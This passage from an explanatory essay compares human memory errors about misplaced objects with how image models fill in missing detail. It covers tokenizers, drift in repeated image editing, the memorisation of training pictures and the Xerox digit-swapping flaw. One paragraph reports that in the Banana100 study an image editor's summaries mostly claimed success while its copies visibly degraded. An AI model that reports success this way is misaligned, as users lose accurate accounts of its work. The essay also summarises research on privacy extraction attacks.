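These summaries all compress a whole picture or story into one vector, so the shift towards the typical might come from that format rather than from the small amount of information stored. *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. Its VAE for coloured digits has a latent map of 16 × 4 × 4 numbers, which keeps a rough layout of the picture, and the researchers set its capacity directly, from 8 nats down to 0.

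With a capacity of 8 nats, or about 11.5 bits, the network reconstructed digits nearly perfectly. As capacity fell, different examples of the same digit and colour became more alike, and at zero they converged on a single prototype. A spatial map therefore collapses in the same way as a short vector, which suggests that limited capacity is the cause.

The capacity figure excludes the digit's identity and colour, which the decoder receives separately from the map. Specifying one of ten digits and one of five colours takes another 5.6 bits. At zero capacity, the program therefore still returns a red 5 when given a red 5, but with none of the original handwriting, much like the label-only system imagined earlier.

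GENESIS also separates losing a detail from failing to find a memory. A second VAE compresses the keys the program uses to search its store. When D'Alessandro and colleagues reduced this VAE's capacity, the program matched pictures to the wrong stored items more often, especially in long lists. The stored content was unaffected, so a memory the program found could still be accurate in every detail.

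### What applies to autoregressive image models

The change of scale in the near and far views depends on the summary. A PixelCNN that receives half of an unusually close view copies those indices into the result, so it can return to the usual scale only in the half it generates. An autoregressive image model that worked from a summary vector would also generate one element at a time, but it would copy nothing from the original, so the scale could change across the whole image. Van den Oord and colleagues' PixelCNN decoder, which works from such a vector, turned one picture of people in a room into pictures of several different rooms.

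The compressed code that minimizes squared error always returns pictures that vary less than the originals. This loss of variety applies only partly to a PixelCNN, which would keep the full variety if it sampled from the exact posterior.

Storing badly predicted details should work at least as well in an autoregressive image model, although none of these papers tests it there. The model already gives each index a probability p, so the index's surprise in bits is −log₂ p. In the earlier example, the probability of circles behind a 5 rose from 1% to 86% as the trace gained four circle elements. If the next circle index is roughly as probable as the circles themselves, its surprise falls from 6.6 bits to 4.4, 2.3, 0.8 and 0.2. A program that stores every index above 2 bits would keep three, and the PixelCNN would then have a 56% chance of continuing with circles. With a threshold of 0.5 bits,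 it would keep four, and the chance would rise to 86%.

In the VAE model, stored pixels don't affect the pixels around them, because the program writes them over a picture the decoder has already finished. A stored fragment of a circle therefore doesn't make the decoder draw the rest of it, and the trace has to include every pixel where the difference between the decoder's picture and the original matters.

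## Experiments on people with objects in expected and unexpected places

People who forget where they saw an object tend to place it where such objects usually belong. Zöllner and colleagues measured this tendency in the experiment that the digit simulation imitates. They used 24 household objects and a virtual flat with a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom. An online survey had confirmed that people associate eight of the objects with each room. For every participant, half the objects were in the expected room and half were in one of the other two.

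Participants moved through the flat on a computer screen, supposedly to get it ready for a date that evening. They carried out 12 tasks, each with a different object, such as finding a recipe in a cookbook and photographing the list of ingredients. The other 12 objects were in the rooms but were not used in any task. The tasks took 6.4 minutes on average, and the participants did not know the purpose of the study.

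Of the 60 people recruited, 51 provided usable data. One day and one week after the visit, they looked at pictures of the 24 objects mixed with 24 new ones and rated how sure they were that they had seen each one. Later in the same session they dragged the 24 real objects to their places on a floor plan. The researchers left out any object that a participant had not recognised, much as the simulation leaves out pictures with the wrong digit.

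On average, participants placed objects they had seen in an expected room 88 units from their true position, and objects they had seen in an unexpected room 238 units away. The doors of any two rooms were 222 units apart, so every placement in a wrong room was at least that far off. When participants had only walked past an object in an unexpected room, they placed it in its expected room more often than in the third, unrelated room, both after a day and after a week. When they had used the object in a task, they showed this preference for the expected room only after a week.

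Using an object also made it easier to recognise. Participants recognised more than 90% of the objects they had used, but only about 70% of the others. But everyone had used the same 12 objects, so those might have been more memorable anyway. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 44 people in which each participant used a different half of the objects. The results after one day showed the same pattern.

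Expectations affected remembered order as well. Participants tried to arrange the 12 tasks in the order they had done them. After a week, they placed tasks with objects from the same category, such as a toaster and a coffee machine, about 0.3 positions closer together than tasks with objects from different categories. Neither the real order nor the order they remembered after one day had this clustering. But the one-week results don't measure forgetting alone, because participants had seen all the objects again in the first test session. They recognised more objects after a week (84%) than after a day (77%).

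### How often people choose the expected room

Zöllner and colleagues show the share of each answer in box plots, without averages. Two later experiments from the same group in Bochum, with nearly the same flat and the same number of objects, give numbers. In *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, Zoellner (the same person, spelled differently), Heinen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 men and reported room choices for the 54 whose later brain scans were usable. On average, these men put 6.2 of the 12 incongruent objects in the true room and 4.1 in the expected one, which leaves about 1.7 for the third room. In *The influence of acute stress on scenario construction*, Klein, Soldan and colleagues (2026) tested women and men and counted only the objects they recognised.

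| Study | People | True room (episodic) | Expected room (semantic) | Third room (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoellner and colleagues | 54 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Klein and colleagues | 87 | 60% | 24% | 16% |

Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. A simple model separates the two. Let r be the probability that a person remembers the true room, and g the probability that someone who does not remember it chooses the expected room. If such a person otherwise picks one of the remaining two rooms at random, then for incongruent objects

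true room = r + (1 − r)(1 − g) / 2

expected room = (1 − r) g

third room = (1 − r)(1 − g) / 2

The 2026 shares give r = 44% and g = 43%, and the 2025 shares give r = 38% and g = 54%. So in both studies, people who had forgotten the room chose the expected one about half the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess.

That is a weak prior for something as predictable as a toaster in a kitchen, but it is close to the right one for this flat, where exactly half of the objects were in their expected rooms. The participants may have noticed the disorder and trusted their general knowledge less. The averages don't show whether this happened, because they would be the same if half of the participants always chose the expected room when in doubt and the other half hardly ever did. The PixelCNN's training data contained no exceptions, so its prior for the usual background should have been much stronger.

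### Confidence as a substitute for attention

Fayyaz and colleagues measured attention by the recognition ratings because the experiment had varied attention at only two levels, by giving half of the objects a task. The ratings offered a finer scale, from −3 (surely not seen) to 3 (surely seen). They also closely followed the use of the objects, averaging 2.4 for objects with a task and 0.9 for the others.

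This makes confidence a reasonable stand-in for attention, but the two differ in two ways. Participants rated their confidence a day or a week after the visit, so a low rating can mean that they had barely looked at the toaster or that they had since forgotten it. The rating also concerns only the object, so someone can be certain of having seen a toaster with no idea where it stood. In the simulation, though, higher attention levels preserve more of both the digit and the background.

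Klein and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of the room. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average was 5.0 for correct answers, 4.5 when people chose the third room and 3.6 when they wrongly chose the expected room. People were therefore least sure of the plausible errors, which fits poorly with the idea that they don't notice when general knowledge has filled a gap. Some participants may have known they had forgotten the room and chosen the kitchen because toasters belong there, while some who chose the third room may have had a vivid but mistaken memory of it.

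Klein and colleagues argue that participants were not guessing, because errors favoured the expected room and participants could take their time and withdraw an answer. That rules out blind guesses, but educated guesses would also favour the expected room. The confidence figures are shaky because they come from the 53 people who gave all three kinds of answer, and the average participant in the whole sample wrongly chose the expected room only about twice and the third room once or twice.

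### Cortisol, ice water and the stress prediction

The 2025 study partly tested the modellers' prediction that stress during recall would increase semantic recall. The day after visiting the flat, 30 of the men took 20 mg of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, and 30 took a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which.

The tablets raised cortisol levels but did not change correct recall or the bias towards expected rooms. In both groups, the bias appeared for objects the men had only walked past, but not for objects they had used.

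Cortisol tablets only partly test a claim about stress, because they don't reproduce the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the faster heartbeat or the feeling of threat. The study also included only men, because hormone levels vary over the menstrual cycle. More importantly, the prediction depends on stress making the original episode harder to recall. The tablets did not have this effect, so they left no additional gaps for general knowledge to fill.

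The 2026 experiment induced stress in half of the participants, who held one hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while an experimenter filmed them. The other half used warm water and were not filmed. The recognition test began half an hour after the start of the water task. Blood pressure and heart rate rose during the ice-water task, and shortly before the test, cortisol was about twice as high in the stressed group as in the control group. Stress did not change the share of correct rooms or the share of expected ones.

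So neither test supported the prediction, but its main assumption also failed both times. Klein and colleagues offer several reasons why stress did not impair memory. Recognition tests provide strong cues and may be less sensitive to stress than free recall, the objects were emotionally neutral, and a test during the stress would also have captured the faster effects of noradrenaline. They suggest that a harsher social stressor, such as the Trier Social Stress Test, might work better.

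Even a successful test would have to detect a fairly small change. If stress lowered r in the simple model from 44% to 30% and left g at 43%, correct answers would fall from 60% to 50%, while answers naming the expected room would rise from 24% to 30% and answers naming the third room from 16% to 20%. Stress would then produce more semantic recall without making people rely more on expectations once they had forgotten. To show a stronger bias, the expected room's share would have to grow proportionally more than the third room's.

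### What the brain scans add

Zoellner and colleagues scanned the men while they looked at pictures of the 24 objects, before the visit to the flat and again the following day. For each object, they measured the pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue and calculated how closely it resembled the patterns for other objects. Before the visit, objects that belong in the same room already produced more similar patterns in visual areas than objects that belong in different rooms.

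The main finding was that, after the visit, the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area involved in recognising objects, represented incongruent objects more like congruent ones of the same category if the men had used them than if they had only walked past them. In the lingual gyrus, another visual area, the resemblance was stronger for incongruent objects the men put in the true room than for those they put in the expected room.

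One might have guessed the reverse, that people would more often remember a toaster as being in the kitchen when their brain's response to it was more kitchen-like. The researchers suggest that paying attention to a misplaced object strengthens the representation of what it is, which also helps people remember where it was. That is possible, but each effect appeared in only one of the four regions they tested for it. The men were also searching the pictures for a fly during these scans, not trying to recall a room. The patterns may therefore reflect how well someone knows an object, and they do not capture the moment when an expected room replaces the true one.

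The companion paper *Cortisol modulates hippocampus activation during semantic substitution in men* (Klein, Zöllner and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans taken during the recognition test itself, apparently from the same 60 men. When the men mistakenly chose the expected room, activity rose in the front part of the parahippocampal region, which other studies link to a sense of familiarity. Cortisol increased activity in the hippocampus during these errors, although the researchers had predicted a decrease. They suggest that the brain was compensating, but cortisol did not change the men's answers, so there is little evidence of what it was compensating for.

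### Older evidence for filling in

The idea that people rebuild memories from general knowledge is much older than the virtual flat experiment. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, after intervals of minutes to years. They dropped details that seemed strange to them and replaced others with familiar ones, so canoes became boats. Bartlett relied mainly on examples. Repeated retelling can also itself change a story, because each version may draw on the previous one as well as the original.

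In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens asked each participant to wait briefly in a real room that appeared to be a student's office, then took them elsewhere and unexpectedly asked what had been in it. People recalled typical office objects best, and some remembered books although the office had none. If the office had contained books, someone who reported them without having noticed any would have been right, and the researchers could not have distinguished the answer from real recall.

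Pernille Hemmer and Mark Steyvers examined this benefit more directly. In one experiment, people saw pictures of fruit and vegetables in various sizes and later reproduced the sizes from memory. Their answers shifted towards the usual size of each item. A Bayesian combination of a noisy trace and a prior predicts this shift. In a later experiment, some participants named the objects they would expect in a scene such as a kitchen, without seeing a photograph. Many of these guesses were correct, because most kitchens contain the usual things. A test that removes the books or moves the toaster therefore exaggerates how often filling in causes errors in everyday life.

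False memories can also arise from word lists. In 1995, building on work by James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of words related to a missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired" for "sleep". People recalled the missing word about as often as words from the middle of the list. Nagy and colleagues reproduced this effect with compressed Wikipedia extracts. The effect resembles completion because the gist of the list produces a plausible extra item. But people may have thought of the missing word while listening, in which case they were remembering their own thought rather than filling a gap during recall.

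In 1989, Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson reported that people who drew close-up photographs from memory included background that had been outside the frame, an error known as boundary extension. In 2020, Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker tested a much more varied set of 1,000 photographs and found that people cut off the edges about as often as they extended them. Intraub disputed their interpretation. A shift in memory towards a typical viewing distance could explain both results, because close views would become wider and distant views narrower. The autoencoder of Spens and Burgess made the same two errors. If so, boundary extension matches image completion less closely than it first seems to, because the drawings show a change in the scale of the whole scene more than an invented strip around its edges.

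There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Zöllner and colleagues cite a study in which children carried out tasks in the buildings of a real museum, with some tasks set in unsuitable places. When the children misremembered where a task had happened, they named the suitable place more often than chance would predict. Fayyaz and colleagues cite an analysis of eight studies in which people described events from their own lives. Accounts with fewer details of the event contained more general knowledge, though this correlation can't show whether the general knowledge replaced those details.

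### Very surprising objects

Other experiments have found that people do not always remember an object worse the less it suits its location, so expectations do not always dominate. Zöllner and colleagues cite work by Küppers and Bayen in which people remembered the source of unexpected items better than that of expected ones. In 2022, Alexander Quent, Andrea Greve and Richard Henson reported a U-shaped relationship, in which people remembered locations best when they were very expected or very unexpected, and worst in between.

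The usual reply is that surprise acts when people first see the object. Zoellner and colleagues say that a highly surprising location leaves a stronger episodic trace, which weakens the bias towards the expected room. The two effects are compatible because surprise affects how much a person stores, while general knowledge affects how they fill in what is missing. In the simple model, surprise raises r and general knowledge determines g.

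The virtual flat was poorly suited to surprising people. Half of the objects were in the wrong room, so each would have stood out less than a single misplaced object. All the placements were also physically possible, and a toaster in a bathroom is strange but not very shocking. There was still a small hint of the effect among objects that participants had only walked past, as they recognised 70% of the incongruent ones and 67% of the congruent ones. They may have noticed a toaster because it was out of place, but still forgotten which room it was in.

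The PixelCNN simulation has no equivalent of this, since it always keeps the same rows of the index matrix, however unusual their content. The Spens and Burgess model does have one, because it stores the pixels its network predicts badly. It would store more of a very strange scene than of a mildly strange one, which could help explain the rise in memory at the unexpected end of the U.

### Why similar errors may have different causes

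When the people in the flat and the PixelCNN get an incongruent context wrong, both return the expected context more often than the third one. In the simulation, an incomplete trace and a network trained on ordinary cases were enough to produce this pattern. The human results also rule out the explanation that memories merely fade and people then answer at random.

They don't show that people and the network arrive at their answers in the same way. The model with r and g reproduces the three shares exactly without images, a codebook or a neural network, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any split of 100% into three parts. A single set of shares is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

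The error may also occur earlier in people than in the simulation, where the stored indices never change and the wrong background therefore arises at recall. People may already have lost the information in the flat, if they looked at a toaster in the bathroom and took in only the toaster. Klein and colleagues discuss another possibility, that an object and a room form a stronger link when they belong together. A person asked about the toaster would then have an old link to the kitchen and a weak new one to the bathroom, and might follow the wrong one without constructing a scene.

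Asking people to choose from three rooms cannot show whether they filled in a remembered scene or reasoned from where the object is usually kept. A PixelCNN has to generate an entire background before a program can classify it, whereas a person can answer "kitchen" without imagining one. Klein and colleagues propose asking people whether they can picture the object in the room and exactly where it stood. Someone who remembers the toaster next to the sink, in a kitchen where it never was, has done something much closer to filling in a picture than someone who reasons that toasters are usually kept in kitchens.

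One result from the flat suggests that people's errors do not all have the same source. After one day, errors clearly favoured the expected room for objects people had only walked past, but none of the three studies (the original experiment, its replication and the cortisol study) found this bias for objects people had used. If all the errors came from the same expectations, the bias should be equally strong for both. People made fewer errors with the objects they had used, which makes a bias harder to detect. But someone who made toast in the bathroom and remembers doing it in the bedroom may also have confused it with another task, with little influence from general knowledge about toasters.

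## Tests of large image generators

The Bochum PixelCNN learned from ten digits and three backgrounds. In 2020 OpenAI tried the same kind of completion on photographs with a much larger network, *Image GPT*. This transformer has the architecture of the language model GPT-2, but it predicts the next pixel instead of the next word. Given the upper half of a photograph, it generated several different lower halves, all plausible.

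In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues trained four versions of a network. The three smaller versions had between 76 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on ImageNet. The largest, with 6.8 billion, was also trained on pictures from the web. The researchers gave the network no information about the two-dimensional layout of a picture. In a picture 32 pixels wide, it had to learn from examples that a pixel and the one 32 places later are vertical neighbours.

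Image GPT uses a palette of 512 colours rather than a codebook of patches, and it leaves the given half of the picture as it is. Apart from colour changes caused by the palette, any difference between a completion and the original is therefore in the half the model generated. Learned patterns guide how the model fills in this half. In OpenAI's example, the model may interpret a mix of brown and green pixels as a branch covered in leaves and continue it as one. The same tendency could do harm if a model had been trained mostly on images of male scientists and completed every scientist as a man.

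The completions are only examples, and OpenAI did not count how often they matched the original. It measured how well the network's internal features can be used to classify pictures. Image GPT is good evidence that a large autoregressive model fills the same gap in many plausible ways, but it provides no error rate for unusual photographs.

### What the tokenizer loses

Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, and Image GPT generated images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Most later autoregressive generators work on an index matrix, as the Bochum model does. Engineers call the encoder, codebook and decoder together a tokenizer, and each index a token.

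A typical current tokenizer reduces a 512 × 512 pixel colour picture to a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with 16,384 possible codes. Each token therefore takes 14 bits, and the whole grid takes 14,336 bits, compared with about 6.3 million for the original picture. The compression ratio is about 439, while for the Bochum digits it was 29.6.

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured what this compression does to writing and faces. It used 6,000 pictures containing 76,126 words and another 6,398 pictures containing 17,700 faces. A tokenizer encoded and then decoded each picture, with no tokens missing and no generator involved. A text-recognition program then tried to read the words, and a face-recognition program compared each face with the original. The test included only words that the text-recognition program had read correctly in the original picture, so nearly all reading failures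 come from the reconstruction.

*InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this test on its own tokenizer and on those of existing generators, including Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro, which handle both text and pictures. A face similarity of 1 would mean the recognition program found no difference.

| Tokenizer | Bits per picture | Small words read correctly | All words read correctly | Face similarity |
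|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen, used in Janus-Pro | 14,336 | 0.67% | 15.0% | 0.25 |
| Emu3.5 | 17,408 | 12.99% | 41.5% | 0.30 |
| InsightTok | 14,336 | 16.44% | 53.1% | 0.36 |

Low resolution explains little of this loss, because the program still read 92.5% of the small words when Wu and colleagues only resized the pictures to 512 × 512 and back. A generator that works from these tokens has therefore lost most small text before it predicts anything.

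This is loss from compression, but it may include some filling in. Tokenizer training usually involves a second network that is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures, which pushes the decoder towards natural-looking detail. If the tokens don't fully specify a face, the decoder may draw a convincing face of someone else. The scores cannot distinguish this kind of error from blur, because a smeared word and a legible but wrong word both count as misread.

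Increasing the LlamaGen tokenizer's grid from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 tokens raised the share of readable words from 15% to 53%. Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to the training set, but this hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 3.0% to 3.9% with the coarse grid and from 26.0% to 27.5% with the fine one.

InsightTok also reached 53%, but without any extra tokens. Yue and colleagues changed the training loss, adding penalties for errors that a text-recognition or face-recognition network can detect. They argue that ordinary losses average over the whole picture, in which writing and faces take up little space. Bates and Jacobs made a similar point about plants, that what a limited code keeps depends on which errors count as serious.

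FID, which measures plausibility, did not reflect this improvement. Reconstructions of ImageNet photographs from LlamaGen and InsightTok both scored 0.69, although one tokenizer preserved three and a half times as many words as the other in the reading test. This is partly because ImageNet contains less writing than the test pictures, but FID would not detect a wrong word anyway if the picture around it looked normal.

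### Copying a picture in full view

A model that receives the whole picture should have no gap to fill. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image editor. They asked it for an exact replica of a picture, then gave it the replica in a new session with the same request, and continued for 100 steps. They did this with 12 starting pictures, usually five times each.

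One picture was a grid of nine cartoon heads whose eyes combined red, orange, purple and blue. The copies lost the exact colours from the second step on, and soon only red and blue were left. Some eyes kept their colour gradients a little longer, but all the gradients were gone within five steps. The model's summary of its reasoning included only red and blue, so the model may have missed the other colours before it began to draw.

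Even a slight preference for the usual can become a large error when each copy depends only on the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each step turns an orange eye red with probability a = 5%, and a red eye orange with probability b = 0.5%. After n steps, the probability that an originally orange eye is orange is

b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) × (1 − a − b)ⁿ

This gives 95% after one step, 61% after ten and 14% after fifty. The figure eventually settles at 9%, whatever the eye's starting colour, so the last copies reflect the model's prior and contain almost nothing of the original.

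The vanished eye colours in *Banana100* fit prior-driven completion, but most of the damage does not. After five to ten steps the copies showed static, a green tint and other visible noise, all unlikely under any sensible prior. Three other editors also degraded the images, each in its own way. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, scattered dots over objects, while Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects from the right side of the picture on the left. Objects that the researchers asked Nano Banana Pro to add sometimes looked cleaner than the background, which makes sense if copying carries old flaws forward and the model generates new objects from scratch.

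The starting pictures were AI-generated, and Nano Banana Pro made 11 of the 13 in the full set. Tang and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to photographs. They also left out photorealistic faces. A model's own pictures probably match what it tends to generate especially well, so results could be worse for unusual photographs.

Neither the model nor the usual quality checks detected the damage in time. The model's summaries mostly reported success and first mentioned noise in the input after an average of 20 to 37 steps, depending on the picture. Of 23 automatic measures that score a picture without comparing it to the original, 21 gave the degraded copies better scores at least sometimes. The score on one of them, BRISQUE, where lower is better, fell from 34.1 for a clean picture to −9.8 after 20 copies. Measures that miss visible noise are unlikely to detect a subtler error,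 such as a change in eye colour.

People ask for a series of small changes more often than for a copy, and the parts they didn't mention should stay the same. *MTEdit* (2026) compared editors over eight successive edits and found that most, including closed commercial models, produced growing visual flaws. Several, including OmniGen2 and the FLUX series, ended up changing the original image far more than requested. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows an example from a model trained without a component meant to preserve identity. A chef's appearance started to change at the first edit and was substantially different by the tenth. The chef remained recognisable when the model was trained with that component.

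*MT Forcing* (2026) likewise reduced drift through training. Over eight edits, the drift-resistance score of the editor SenseNova-U1.5 fell from 4.09 to 3.03 before the new training, but stayed between 4.20 and 4.35 after it. Points that should have stayed in place also moved 88% less. If the encoder did not change during training, the model already had the information needed to preserve the picture but did not use it. This failure is more like the unused clue in the earlier analysis of fixed orders than a detail lost in the tokenizer.

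Drift can happen in a single edit. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) compared the aesthetic scores of edited pictures with the score of the original. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 differed from the original's by 2.27 after the first edit and 2.18 after the third, so the first edit gave the picture a more polished look and the style changed little after that. The difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was small but grew from 0.05 to 0.32. The newer GPT-Image-1.5 differed by only 0.15 after the third edit, so scale does not make such restyling unavoidable. OpenAI has not made public how its two models generate pictures, so their scores are weak evidence about autoregressive models in particular.

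One remedy is to edit only part of the image. *Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts out the region that needs changing, edits it and blends it back into the untouched picture, so the model cannot redraw the rest.

None of these tests or tokenizer measurements involves hiding a growing share of a large generator's tokens and recording how often an unusual detail survives. Using a finer token grid comes closest, but that changes how heavily a program compresses the picture, not which parts it keeps. It is therefore unknown whether a large model needs a larger or smaller share of an unusual background than the Bochum model did to restore the rest.

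### Unusual details lost on the way through words

Models that only answer questions about pictures also give answers based on expectations rather than on what is visible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed such models a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs were visible. The models often answered two.

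The researchers wanted to know whether the models were unable to count the legs or could count them but relied on what they had learned about birds in training. They tested the models on 1,160 pictures, 510 of which broke a familiar pattern, and first gave them up to 32 solved examples with other pictures. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 percentage points on the unusual pictures and by only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The examples did not change the model's weights, so it must already have been able to detect much of what it had got wrong.

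Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples direct the model towards the visible evidence, and they found that its attention shifted from the word "peacock" to the word "leg". The examples may also have weakened the model's expectations. Wherever possible, half the examples broke the usual pattern, which suggests that exceptions are common in this test, much as the disorder in the virtual flat may have suggested to participants that their knowledge of kitchens was unreliable there. Counting accuracy rose by 29.4 points on unusual animals but fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones, which is consistent with a weaker prior.

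This kind of mistake spreads when a system describes a picture in words and then draws a new one from the description. In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran seven systems through this loop repeatedly. A brown bus became yellow, four clocks became many, and a city appeared around an empty road. BAGEL preserved the meaning over many rounds, while VILA-U and Janus lost it quickly despite scoring well on single steps.

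In this loop the caption is the trace, so if it says "a bus" and leaves out "brown", the generator has to supply a colour. The describing step can also introduce errors. In one example from *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), a system mistook a cow for a pig. Hardly anything of the original reaches the second picture directly, so the loop is a poor measure of how well a model copies what it sees. It measures how much a caption keeps and how the model fills in the rest.

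The drift does not always follow the expected stereotype. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) started with two collections of photographs of people. After the loop, the people tended to look younger across all emotions and activities. Pictures of sport shifted towards women, although earlier work had found that models associate sport with men. A generator's prior is what it tends to draw for a given caption, which can differ from how often things occur in the world or in its training set.

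### Training pictures that come back almost exactly

Given part of a training picture, a large model sometimes reproduces the rest accurately, down to small details, instead of filling in something merely plausible. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found this in three generators trained on ImageNet, in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*. For each model, they chose 5,000 training pictures that it seemed likely to have memorised, gave it part of each, and checked whether it produced a near-identical copy.

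| Model | How it generates a picture | Training pictures returned |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | Whole grids, from coarse to fine | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | One token at a time | 36 |
| MAR-H | Groups of tokens, using a small diffusion network | 5 |

The 698 near-identical pictures are 14% of those tried with VAR-d30, but about one in 1,800 of the roughly 1.3 million in the training set. A picture counted as near-identical if it scored at least 0.75 in a copy-detection program. No returned picture matched its original token for token.

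In a control test, the same method never reproduced a picture that had been kept out of training, which rules out good guessing. A partial picture from outside the training set contains just as much information as one from inside it, so the missing details of the 698 pictures must have come from the model's weights, with the supplied part serving as a cue. In the Bochum experiments, by contrast, information about the circles could come only from the trace.

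Exact recall follows naturally from the training objective. If only one training picture has a certain upper half, the best prediction for the training set gives that picture's lower half a probability of 100%. The model has to share strokes and textures between pictures only because it lacks the capacity, or the training time, to learn each one separately. VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, about 1,600 per training picture, while the smallest version has 310 million, about 240 per picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues could not recover any pictures from the smaller versions of the three models.

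Duplicates in the training set favour recall. Suppose 100 different training pictures share an upper half and each continues differently. A model that matched the training set would give each continuation a probability of 1%. If one of these pictures appeared 100 times, its continuation would account for 100 of 199 cases, or about 50%, and a program that always takes the most probable answer would return it every time. Training on each extra copy can also adjust the weights further towards that picture. This may be why the leading models in *Modal Aphasia* could reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly, since the web contains many copies of it. The models confused important details when asked to describe the same artwork in words, so a detail stored in the weights may be available for drawing but missing from a caption.

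Many of the training pictures recovered from the three ImageNet models had unusual backgrounds, although unusual backgrounds were the hardest to recall in the digit experiments. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that a piece of a strange background points to the one training picture that had it, whereas a piece of lawn could belong to thousands. A strange background helps only if it was in the training set. Otherwise, the model has no stored picture to reproduce and fills in common patterns instead.

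The weights contain some information about many more pictures than the model can reproduce, enough to make it respond slightly differently to pictures it has seen. In a separate test, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to tell which pictures VAR-d30 had seen in training. They correctly identified 94.6% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With the smallest version of the model, they correctly identified only 3.1%.

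Recall of individual training pictures also seems partly separable from the general prior. In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) found that memorisation arises early in models that work from coarse to fine and strengthens as the resolution rises. In models that predict one token after another, it is concentrated in the later stages of processing. Intervening on the components that memorised most left far fewer training pictures recoverable and hardly reduced the quality of new pictures.

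### From stored examples to new pictures

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *In Search of Dispersed Memories*, Ambrogioni (2024) proved that during the last steps, a diffusion model trained perfectly on a finite set of patterns behaves like a modern Hopfield network, which belongs to the same family as the fast memory in Spens and Burgess's model.

The reason lies in how an ideal model would judge a noisy picture x. It would weigh every training picture yₙ by how likely that picture plus noise is to give x:

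wₙ = exp(−‖x − yₙ‖² / 2s²) / Σₘ exp(−‖x − yₘ‖² / 2s²)

Here s is the amount of noise the model assumes. Suppose two training pictures are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from x. With s² = 10, the nearer picture has a weight of 52%, so both affect the result. With s² = 0.1, the nearer picture's weight is 99.995%. As the noise disappears, the ideal model settles on a single stored picture and can never produce a new one.

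Actual diffusion models produce new pictures, so they must do more than store each training picture as a separate point. A network with limited capacity can't represent a million separate points, so it has to learn what the pictures share, and it then also gives probability to pictures between and beyond them. A large network trained on few pictures should mostly recall them, and should produce more new combinations as the number of pictures grows. Ambrogioni treats recall and new combination as ends of one continuum. At the recall end, a memory is a fixed point. Further along, it becomes a region where some features are fixed and the model rebuilds the others, which can vary, from context.

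The same should hold for autoregressive models, because they too would reproduce their training set if they fitted it perfectly. It is harder to compare how far autoregressive and diffusion models have moved along the continuum. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) needed 175 million generated pictures to find 50 memorised ones, while they needed 5,000 to find 698 with VAR-d30, an autoregressive model. But they gave VAR-d30 part of each training picture, which is a far stronger cue than the caption or class label given to the diffusion models. VAR-d30 also had more than twice as many parameters as those diffusion models.

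## Cases from scanning, compression and image enhancement

Ordinary products also make plausible errors, which can be checked against the original when it survives. In July 2013, a Xerox office machine changed the floor areas on a scanned building plan. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, one figure changed from 21.11 to 14.13. The new numbers were sharp and neatly placed, and the users noticed the error only because a much smaller room next door was labelled with a larger area.

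The chatbot Grok is the only system in this section known to have used an autoregressive image model. The other cases are evidence about substitution and filling-in generally, and only indirectly about models like the PixelCNN.

### Digits copied from elsewhere on the page

David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* traces the error to a step called pattern matching. The machine cuts the page into small segments, groups the ones that look alike, and stores one representative of each group. For the other members, it stores only where the representative should go. If a 6 ends up in a group represented by an 8, the file has a perfectly formed 8 in its place.

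Kriesel could not inspect the program, but an illustrative calculation shows how this can happen. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in the 7-point type he used for one test is about 14 pixels high and 10 wide. If closing the gap in a 6 to make an 8 takes eight pixels, the two shapes differ in about 6% of their 140 pixels. A program that groups shapes differing by less than 10% would treat them as the same.

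The stored representatives work much like the codebook of a VQ-VAE, except that they come from the page itself rather than from training images. The only prior is the built-in assumption that similar shapes are the same character. The process uses no generative model and doesn't estimate which number is likely, but that assumption is enough to produce a plausible and unfaithful page. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, and someone noticed the error only because such tables usually list their figures in ascending order.

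JBIG2, the file format Xerox used, also allows lossless pattern matching, which stores the difference between each segment and its representative. The decoder can then restore a 6 that was matched to an 8. Spens and Burgess's model corrects its summaries similarly, by storing the pixels it predicts badly.

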